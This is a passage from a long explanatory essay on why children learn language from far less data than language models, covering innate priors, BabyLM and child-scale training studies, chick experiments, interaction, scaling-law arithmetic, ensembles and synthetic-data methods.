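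According to Patel, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued in an interview that loss functions, which define what the brain learns to achieve, were evolution's more important discovery. He had developed the idea with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They proposed that different parts of the brain learn to minimise different kinds of error, and that the kinds of error change as a child develops. A language model, by contrast, uses the same loss throughout pretraining.

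Innate rewards could reduce the data a child needs by changing what the child attends to. A crude preference for anything with two dark spots above a third would make a baby look at faces, and the rest of the brain could then learn to tell people apart. The preference might take only a few genes to build. A baby who enjoys hearing speech and getting a response will also collect much more useful data about language than one who is equally interested in every sound.

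Curiosity is the reward AI researchers have tested most. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points, and it beat an average human player on all 57 games in a standard set. Earlier systems had made almost no progress on some of these games because they rarely scored any points by chance. But better rewards can make a task learnable without making learning fast. Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames for the slowest game, which would be decades of play for a person.

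The genome has tens of megabytes to spare, so it could hold all of these candidates at once. They differ in how easily engineers could reproduce them. If the main ingredient is a single learning rule, one discovery might be enough, but if it is hundreds of separate rewards that switch on at different ages, engineers would have to work out each one or find them through a long search.

### Installing priors in language models

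Researchers have tried to give networks useful biases before training them on any language. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a Bayesian program that can learn artificial languages from a few examples. One language consists of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program succeeds because it favours simple rules, but it is too slow to learn English.

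To pass the bias on, they trained a neural network on 25,000 artificial languages, with simple ones appearing most often. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. They tested the resulting network on 56 new languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program, while the prepared network nearly matched the program.

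The benefit mostly disappeared on real language. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67, against 19.75 for an ordinary one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The bias helped more with less data, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text. The prepared networks were usually better at deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble patterns in the artificial languages.

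Researchers disagree about what the network had inherited. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practice on a single well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000 languages. They think the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a general preference for simple rules. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, found that the prepared network did worse on new strings if they trained it for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had. They also tested the network on strings of As followed by the same number of Bs. After seeing 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, it could count correctly only up to 38, whereas the Bayesian program had learned the exact rule.

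The experiment doesn't include anything like a genomic bottleneck, either. At 4 bytes each, the network's roughly 17 million starting weights take up about as much space as the entire preserved part of the human genome. The original rules for generating simple languages are much shorter. A genome could contain something like those rules, but it would also need a way to build a brain that follows them. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people's biases take the form of starting weights.

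A network can also acquire a prior by training on data that a short program generates. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained models on moving patterns before giving them any text. Each pattern is a 12-by-12 grid of cells. Each cell has ten possible states, and a randomly chosen rule determines its next state from its neighbours. The rule is different for every sequence, so a model has to infer it from the preceding steps to predict what comes next.

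After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models that had skipped this stage. Lee and colleagues measured speed by the total number of tokens, including the artificial ones, needed to reach the same loss, so the speedup is a direct gain in data efficiency. Final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower. Training on the patterns also worked better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of extra text at the same stage. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones. Gains on reasoning tests were small. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

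This result is consistent with the difference between ideal learners and learners with limited computation. An ideal learner would gain almost nothing from the patterns, because the program that generates them is so short that the learner could have found their structure on its own. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that a learner with limited computation can still learn a lot from data generated by simple rules.

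Animals may do something similar. In mice and ferrets, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and these waves help organise the connections between the eyes and the brain. So the genome can supply practice data as well as wiring.

The machine gains are still much smaller than the data gap. Making up a factor of 250,000 would take about 26 independent improvements of 1.6 times each. It would take five or six tenfold gains like the one on artificial languages, but nobody has shown a gain that large on natural language from an installed prior. The experiments were early attempts with priors that researchers had guessed at, so they set no upper limit on what evolution might have found.

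### Skills too recent to inherit

Sutskever's argument for a better general way of learning relies on skills too new for evolution to have prepared us for specifically. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and most could not read until the last two centuries. Symbolic algebra is a few hundred years old, and computer programming is less than a hundred.

A skill such as reading can draw on much older abilities. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that people read with a part of the visual cortex that evolved to recognise objects and faces. Practised readers use nearly the same area whether they read English or Chinese.

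Culture has also adapted to the brain. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught a person made-up names for moving coloured shapes, tested what that person remembered, and taught those answers to the next person. After ten people, the names had become much easier to learn, although nobody had tried to improve them. Real languages, alphabets and number systems have passed through far more learners. They may suit human biases so well that people look like better learners than they would on unfamiliar material. A language model has to learn the same languages, which did not adapt to its biases.

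Children learn to talk without lessons, but most need years of teaching before they can read well. We would expect this if they inherit biases specific to speech but only general ones that help with reading. The difference isn't conclusive evidence, because children also hear speech for thousands of hours before they see much print. Even so, reading and algebra are better tests of general learning ability than speech is.

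## Machines trained on the data of one childhood

The most direct way to separate the effects of the learner from those of its data is to train a machine on roughly what a child receives. If children need few words because they also see, hear and touch so much, a machine with the same experience should do about as well, but it should fall behind if children have a better learning method or useful inherited biases. Researchers have tried this with children's language, video from cameras on children's heads, and newborn chicks, whose surroundings are simple enough to simulate.

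If a network learns a skill from one child's data, the skill doesn't require an undiscovered learning method. Failure is less informative, because the recordings may have left out something the network needed.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM challenge has run every year since 2023, with separate tracks for models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The organisers supply text that loosely imitates the language a child encounters, but entrants may also choose their own. About 29% of the larger collection is conversation with children, and the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles, a simplified encyclopedia and conversations between adults (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

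The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

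Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on trillions of words. But the entries did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. A study that won an award at the workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words were far worse at this than children.

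The 2026 round shows the same unevenness. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September. They scored 67 to 73% on BLiMP, but 36 to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored 17 to 29% on keeping track of objects moved between boxes. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best score for basic world knowledge in the 100-million-word track was 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

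The BLiMP scores are lower than the 81% that an entry reached in 2024, before BabyLM limited training to ten passes over the text. Charpentier and colleagues say that extra passes improved the 2024 models, so the limit is probably one reason for the drop, but the training text and test software have also changed.

The contest has also become a less strict test of learning from little data. BabyLM's 2026 rules let entrants in both English tracks use feedback from a teacher model, which may itself have learned from far more text. The entry with the highest overall score in September came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that did the research itself. The entry averaged 42.25 across nine tests. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives the average for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline as 37.38.

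### What won and what failed

The winning entries mostly changed the network or the task it trained on. The 2023 winner let each layer of the network draw on all earlier layers. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. Hiding different words on each pass makes many training exercises from one sentence, and the model can use the words on both sides of each gap. One of the 2025 winners chose which words to hide based on which ones the model still predicted poorly.

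Progress has slowed since GPT-BERT. The organisers retrained it under the ten-pass limit as a baseline for 2025. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, higher than the winning entry's 58.4.

These methods are also less like a child's experience than plain next-word prediction, because a child can't hear the end of a sentence before the beginning. Bazin and colleagues found that the best model trained only to predict the next word scored 75% on BLiMP after 100 million words, 11 points below GPT-BERT. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, but not yet by mechanisms plausible for people.

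Ordering text from easy to hard was one of the most popular ideas, and it mostly failed. Entrants ranked text by sentence length, vocabulary variety and how deeply phrases were nested, but none of these orderings gave consistent gains. One 2026 entry gained 8.5 points on a supplementary grammar test from its ordering but scored slightly lower on BLiMP. Orderings based on how much each piece of text affects the model's predictions have done better.

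It also seems to matter little whether the text resembles speech to children. Bazin and colleagues point to models trained on 4.3 million words of child conversations, which got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as many words of Wikipedia. They reason that if language models learned as children do, more childlike data should help, so models and children probably learn differently. However, Tsimane children hear very little speech directed at them and still learn to talk, so it isn't clear how much this kind of speech should help any learner.

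The most important ability these models still lack is in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least 25 times the larger BabyLM limit.

### Sentences that children rarely hear

Broad grammar tests mostly cover patterns that are common in speech. Linguists have long been more interested in rules that children learn even though they almost never hear a sentence that would teach them. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, because what they hear fits many possible grammars and they still settle on the right one.

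Forming a question is the standard example. To turn "The boy who can swim will win" into a question, English speakers move the second auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences could just as well conclude that the first auxiliary moves, and say "Can the boy who swim will win?" By one estimate, fewer than one in a thousand sentences spoken to children could correct this mistake.

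Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four such patterns. Besides questions, they covered:

- **Binding**, the rule that in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word must refer to the girl.
- **Islands**, the phrases from which a question word can't be taken, which is why nobody says "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
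- **Wanna**, which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained networks from scratch on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three-quarters of the words were transcribed speech. They also made versions of these three sets without any sentence that directly demonstrated the rules. Each network judged 4,500 pairs of sentences. The table shows the results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, beside the scores of older children in earlier studies.

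| Pattern | 10 million words, no direct examples | 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 GB of text | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 95% | 78% at 4; 93% at 4 to 5 (different types) |
| Questions | 56% | 52% | 79% | 80% at about 5 |
| Binding | 53% | 73% | 78% | 89% at 6 |
| Wanna | 78% | 92% | 44% | no comparable score |

Trained on 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four patterns without seeing direct examples of any, so they must have learned something useful from related sentences. This is evidence against the claim that children's input contains nothing from which to learn these rules, although the 53% score on binding is barely better than guessing.

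The models improved much more slowly than children, who score about 58% on binding at age four and 89% at six. The transformers were still improving at 100 million words, which is more than most six-year-olds have heard. Their score rose from 62% at 50 million words to 73% at 100 million when the text included direct examples, although Yang and colleagues describe the networks as levelling off near 75%. The results show that these networks need more data than children, but not where they would stop improving. GPT-2, with dozens of times more text, did only slightly better, while GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the test.

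More text did not help the models with questions at all. Direct examples didn't make a consistent difference either, so a shortage of the right sentences can't be the whole explanation. The comparison with children is approximate, because children had to act out sentences or say them aloud, while the models only had to compare two probabilities.

The researchers then tried giving small networks the sort of bias a child might have. They trained some on nested brackets before any English, guided the attention of others with grammatical diagrams of each sentence, and made others give more weight to recent words at first, to imitate a toddler's short memory. The diagrams improved broad grammar scores most, and the focus on recent words also improved them. But no bias helped consistently with the four difficult patterns. Bazin and colleagues cautiously conclude that BabyLM and related work have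 neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that children need inborn grammar.

### One model per child

These training sets mix speech from many families with a lot of written text, but a child grows up in one home. In the BabyView project, families record everyday life with a camera on a young child's head. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained separate models on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and other models on mixtures of those transcripts.

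Models trained on a single family's speech chose the grammatical sentence 55% of the time on average, while a model trained on the speech of all 20 families did so 67% of the time. On tests of world knowledge and of whether a new kind of animal inherits the properties of its category, scores stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Scores differed by several points even between models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families. More varied grammatical patterns in the speech were among the things that went with higher scores.

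Feng and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict the age at which children learn particular words. The models' word probabilities predicted this no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained each model on 100,000 words from one of 16 children. They repeated the sampling and training nine times per child and tested all 144 models on speech from every home. Each child's models predicted speech from that child's own home better, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. The advantage was still about 0.46 bits on recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

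Most of this advantage came from vocabulary. Words missing from a model's training data made up 6% of the test but accounted for 95% of the advantage. Some were probably names of people and things particular to one home. The researchers also built a much simpler program that counts sequences of up to five words, and it produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. Even with improved training settings, the neural network predicted speech better than this program only after training on somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words. Mixing speech from more children helped models predict speech from the whole group, but did not clearly improve their grammar.

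These studies are weaker evidence about the data gap than their design might suggest, because the recordings cover so little of each child's life. At Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, 100,000 words is about five days of listening, and the average family in *Baby Scale* contributed about a week's worth. A week-old baby shows no knowledge of grammar either. Even the 4.7 million words in the newer collection amount to only about eight months of listening.

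Longer recordings may change this. In November 2026, Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni reported in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that a network trained on audio from a thousand days of infants' lives had learned vocabulary at a rate matching that of real children. If the network matched children in the shape of its vocabulary growth curve as well as in total vocabulary, the result would conflict with Frank's finding that language models' learning does not accelerate.

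### Seeing through a child's camera

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one Australian boy, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This was about 1% of his waking life. The model learned from 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

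One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar otherwise. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of the ball end up with similar lists, even without labels showing which object a word refers to.

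The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from the boy's videos, only one of which showed what the word named. The model chose the right frame 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scored 67% on the same test after training on 400 million captioned images, over 10,000 times the number of utterances in the boy's model's training data.

Matching words with sights is enough to learn some first words from a small part of one childhood, without inborn assumptions about what words mean. But the model did much worse on photographs of objects against a plain background, averaging 35%, whereas two-year-olds readily recognise a cup in a picture book. The model also received written words, while a baby has to find words in a continuous stream of sound.

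In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained general-purpose networks on up to 200 hours of video from a single child, without any language. Averaged over a range of recognition tests, the best networks did about 70% as well as one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The networks learned broad categories of objects without any labels.

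Two hundred hours is only a few per cent of a two-year-old's waking life, so the shortfall could be due to a lack of data. In an earlier paper, Orhan estimated that a network of 2.5 billion parameters could recognise objects about as well as adults after 20,000 hours of sharper video, roughly as much as a child has seen by the age of five. But he extrapolated this from networks trained on at most 5,000 hours.

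The BabyView recordings, which Bria Long and colleagues introduced in 2024, are sharper and come from many more children. Models improved with more of the video but still did worse than models trained on selected images. One reason may be that what children hear at home often doesn't match what they see. Alvin Tan and colleagues (2025) found that moments like hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in sight were much rarer in these videos than similar matches are in the datasets developers use. Children therefore learn from fewer and messier pairs of words and sights.

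### Chicks and networks in the same room

Nobody can record and control everything a child sees, but Samantha Wood, Justin Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University can do both with chicks. They hatch the chicks in darkness and raise each one in a chamber where the only object is on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and stay close to it. In the second week, one screen shows the familiar object from new angles while the opposite screen shows an unfamiliar object. Most chicks go to the familiar one, so they have learned to recognise it from angles they have never seen.

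For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and trained transformers on images recorded from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving around it. The transformers started from random parameters and learned by giving similar codes to images that came close together in time. Like the chicks, they could then recognise the object from new angles. An earlier study by the same laboratory had found this ability in convolutional networks. In 2024, Pandey and colleagues reported that networks that learned from timing also resembled the chicks in which angles were hard for them.

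The machine matched the animal at this skill when trained on nearly the same visual data. Vision transformers have few built-in assumptions about images, so the result is strong evidence that recognising an object from new angles needs neither a special learning method nor detailed innate knowledge.

The match is incomplete because the networks received information that the chicks never had. A chick shows what it has learned by walking to one of the screens, but to test the networks, the researchers first had to train a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects.

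Chicks outperformed machines when the machines also had to control their own movements. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024), Manju Garimella and colleagues used learning programs to control simulated chicks, which could move and look around a virtual chamber freely. The programs received internal rewards for exploring, but no labels. The real chicks had seen one object on one background, and all of them recognised it on new backgrounds and from new angles. None of the simulated chicks did, as they had learned the object and its background as a single picture. In an earlier version of the test, in which the background stayed the same, almost all the real chicks recognised the object from new angles, while the simulated ones mostly could not.

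Since the visual data were closely matched, these failures must come from the learners rather than from poorer visual data. They could reflect a worse way of learning, the lack of a chick's inherited tendency to separate objects from backgrounds, or the difficulty of learning to see and act at once. A chick is also born with much other visual machinery. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

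### Interaction and choice

Except for the simulated chicks, these machines learned from recordings of someone else's experience. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues that this leaves out the main way children learn, which is by trying things out. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy describe language models as a way of passing on what people already know, whereas children discover new facts by acting on the world.

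In *Constructing language*, Caroline Rowland and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that children learn words while they move, handle things and respond to people, and that what they can already do changes what they experience next. According to an announcement of the paper, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

There is good evidence that action and company affect learning. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth. Those that rode did not at first, but caught up after a few days of moving freely. A machine trained on video from a child's head camera is like the riding kitten, because it sees the results of movement but doesn't control it.

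In a comparable study of speech, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) had American nine-month-olds spend about five hours over four weeks with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with them. The babies became as good at telling apart two Mandarin sounds as babies in Taiwan. Other babies got the same material, and so the same number of words, on video or audio, but learned nothing measurable.

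Part of this benefit may be irrelevant to machines. A lively adult makes a baby pay attention, but a neural network processes every word of its training text regardless. The adult also responds to what the baby does and looks at things while naming them, and a transcript leaves out both kinds of information.

Preschool children also choose experiences that teach them something. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) showed children a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Children tended to keep playing with the box if an adult had always pressed both levers together, so they couldn't tell which lever did what, but they preferred a new toy if they had seen each lever work separately.

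In principle, choosing examples can save an enormous amount of data. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary somewhere between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one point lies above or below it. With random examples, the gap around the boundary shrinks slowly. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining gap halves it each time:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{2}{n}, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{chosen}} = 2^{-n}$$

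To narrow the gap to a thousandth takes about 2,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

Asking questions reduces the data needed to learn vocabulary by much less, because one question can't reveal the names of a thousand objects. If a language had 10,000 equally common words, a child who heard them at random would need to hear about 98,000 words to encounter every one. A child who could ask for a new word each time would need only 10,000, about a tenth as many. Real words vary greatly in frequency, which makes asking about rare ones more useful. But children learn a lot of language before they can ask about anything.

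People do not get the full benefit of choosing their own examples either. Rui Castro and colleagues (2008) gave adults a boundary problem like the one above. Those who chose their own examples learned faster than those who got random ones, but choosing helped them much less than it helped a program that chose optimally.

So far, interaction has not made language models much more data-efficient. BabyLM added a track for it in 2025, and the winning model wrote story endings that a larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the version of GPT-BERT that learned only from text. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) tried training a model on conversation alone and then rewarding it for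 better replies. The model became good at recognising how a conversation should continue but did worse than other models on most standard tests.

These are weak imitations of what a toddler does. A model that writes a story and gets a score has not picked anything up, followed anyone's gaze or asked for an object, so the results can't show that interaction is unimportant to children. But Gopnik and Rowland haven't shown that interaction makes children thousands of times more data-efficient. Tsimane and Tseltal children seem to learn to talk without much conversation, though they still touch things and choose where to look.

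## Whether larger models and more computation close the gap

Most networks trained on child-scale data are tiny compared with a brain. Frank's had 124 million parameters, whereas the brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The difference could matter a lot because larger networks learn more from each example. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen calls this one of the most universal patterns in how networks improve with size. An animal has only one lifetime to gather data, so very large brains may have evolved because they learn more from it.

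One view is that people's data efficiency doesn't depend on a special learning method, and that AI systems will match it once they are big enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is only 20 to 30 times larger than these models.

### How much data an infinitely large model would save

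Patel's reply rests on a scaling law from DeepMind. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their final loss $L$ with a formula now named after Chinchilla, the model they built using the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that nothing can remove, the middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. The formula for Frank's small models had the same first and last terms but no middle term.

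The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when moving a little from size to data, or back, makes no difference. This happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. If the model then becomes infinitely large, its size term disappears, and the data term can grow to $1 + \beta/\alpha$ times its old value without raising the loss. The smaller amount of data $D'$ that gives this value satisfies:

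$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28, which makes the saving about 8.5-fold. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit and re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the saving to about 7-fold. So Patel's figure of roughly ten is about right. If the data gap is 250,000, even an infinitely large model would leave a factor of about 30,000 unexplained.

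However, this applies only to models that divide computation between size and data in the best way. Developers usually train smaller models on more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say leading models go up to 100 times beyond the optimal ratio of data to size. Limited size then causes a larger share of the loss, so increasing it saves more data:

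| Change to the model | Data saved, original exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times larger, starting from the optimal ratio | 4.5-fold | 4-fold |
| Infinitely large, starting from the optimal ratio | 8.5-fold | 7-fold |
| Infinitely large, starting from 100 times the optimal ratio | 140-fold | 180-fold |

Even the largest of these savings would leave a gap of over 1,000.

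A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it holds the loss fixed at the level of a leading model, which people don't reach. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to be better than people at predicting the next token. So people don't match a leading model's loss with a tiny fraction of its data. They predict text less well, though they are better at some other things.

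We can also apply the original formula to a brain-sized network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 130 million tokens, about what a 12-year-old has heard. The size term is 0.007 and the data term is 2.2, giving a total loss of about 3.9, compared with 1.9 for Chinchilla. This network would therefore be bad at predicting text, almost entirely for lack of data. But we can't determine from the formula whether it could hold a conversation, so the calculation doesn't establish Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

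This is also a huge extrapolation, since the largest model in the original fit was about 6,000 times smaller than 100 trillion parameters. And the formula assumes that every token is new and that the training method stays the same. When developers repeat text, the size and data terms are no longer independent. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repetition adds loss, which grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model size to unique data. Enlarging the model can then make it worse unless the training method changes too.

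### Repetition, regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, fitting chance patterns in the data as models do after too many passes. The fix was again a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which is a form of regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting). For the largest models, the best penalty was over 30 times the usual strength.

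Larger models then did better again, and their loss closely followed:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

Here $N$ is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla formula, so extra size helps quickly but its benefit also runs out quickly. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 times less data than the standard method to reach the same loss, and an infinitely large one would need only 2.29 times less.

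Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better. Each model in such an ensemble starts from different random parameters and is trained on the text in a different order, so the models make somewhat different mistakes. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single infinitely large model. The 5.17-fold saving is the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold saving.

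The final model doesn't need to be so large. When the researchers trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Extra size seems to help a network find a good solution more than store it. The brain may do something loosely similar, since children have more synapses than adults and lose many as they grow up.

None of these methods changed how quickly the loss falls as the amount of data grows. Kim and colleagues tested them on up to 1.6 billion tokens and found data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 in every case. If that continues, the best method will reduce the data needed by about the same factor at any scale, and much larger savings will be very hard to achieve. The fivefold saving came from reducing the removable part of the loss by about a third. With the same exponent, a 250,000-fold saving would require reducing it by about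 95%.

Changes to training can still help models learn more from repeated text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that batch size, the number of texts a model processes between updates, matters much more when text repeats. Small batches give noisier updates, which seem to make overfitting less likely. Min also cut the text into different sequences on every pass and changed how the model represents words. Together, these changes raised the most useful number of passes over a billion tokens from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 240 for one a tenth of that size.

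However, small batches make training slower, because they require many more updates and the updates must run one after another. Adding chips would therefore help only partly. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters would need over 20 years of training to learn nearly everything it could from 10 trillion unique tokens.

### A contest with a child's amount of text

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest run by the AI research company Q Labs, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text, close to the amount of language a 12-year-old has heard. It ranks their models by loss on other web text. In the unlimited track, entrants may use up to 64 high-end chips for a week, about 100,000 times the computation needed to train a simple model on one pass through the text.

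The contest started in February 2026 with a loss of 3.402. Three weeks later, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, with a tenth as much training data. By late April the lowest loss was 3.001, from a run that used about 350 times as many chip-hours as the starting entry.

Much of the improvement came from computation that adds little or nothing to a model's size. One design uses a network with 30 layers. From halfway through training, the network runs its intermediate results through ten of the middle layers four extra times before making a prediction. Another entry trained its models one after another, each learning partly from the predictions of the one before. Researchers who equate the brain with a very large network usually count only its synapses, but signals in the brain also pass through the same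 circuits repeatedly.

The contest is a good test of learning from little text, but its tenfold saving is much less impressive as progress towards human data efficiency. It shows that a model trained on 100 million tokens can match one trained on a billion, but even the billion-token model is very weak by current standards. The usual gap between humans and models is between a similar amount of language and tens of trillions of tokens.

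### Making new text from old

Another way to use computation is to have a model write more training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of similar documents in a training set and trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They then used the model to write new documents based on the rest of the collection. Given a review of coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so a model can fail to learn what two documents about the same idea have in common.

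In the smaller experiment, the researchers had 10 billion tokens of real text and added 75 billion tokens of generated text. They compared the resulting model with one that read the real text 20 times and another that had 20 times as much real text. All three models processed the same total number of tokens. Accuracy on question-answering tests rose from 47.7% with repetition alone to 50.0% with generated text and 53.2% with more real text. Adding generated text provided 42% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text.

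The generated text was worth less than 42% of the extra data, because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, as Yang and colleagues point out. On that assumption, a 3.5-fold increase in data would give 42% of the benefit of a 20-fold increase. In a larger experiment with 50 billion tokens of real text, the same calculation gives about a threefold increase. However, generated text provided only a sixth of the possible improvement in predicting one collection of web pages in that experiment. Automated checks also found factual errors in 15% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

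Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, reduced the real data needed 1.48-fold by having a model rewrite each document 32 times. They reduced it 1.8-fold by splitting documents into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next. But the model that did the writing, Meta's Llama 3.1, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Some of the improvement may come from that earlier training, although the researchers expect similar gains from a model trained only on the original text, given enough text and computation.

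### What the savings are measured against

Every saving of this kind depends on the baseline. Lee and colleagues trained models on artificial grid patterns before training them on language, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports an attempt to reproduce their result. With the original settings, training on the patterns first reduced perplexity by 5.4%. A different choice of random starting values improved both models, but it improved the model trained only on language more, and the advantage disappeared.

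The artificial patterns still helped when they were added to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, with extra computation, but no longer helped at a billion tokens. When total computation was equal, repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss than spending part of the computation on any of the artificial data. This is reason to doubt that many small improvements will add up to a large one, because some may only make up for a badly chosen baseline.

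The savings also overlap. Q Labs built on Kim and colleagues' methods, so we can't multiply its tenfold saving by their fivefold one.

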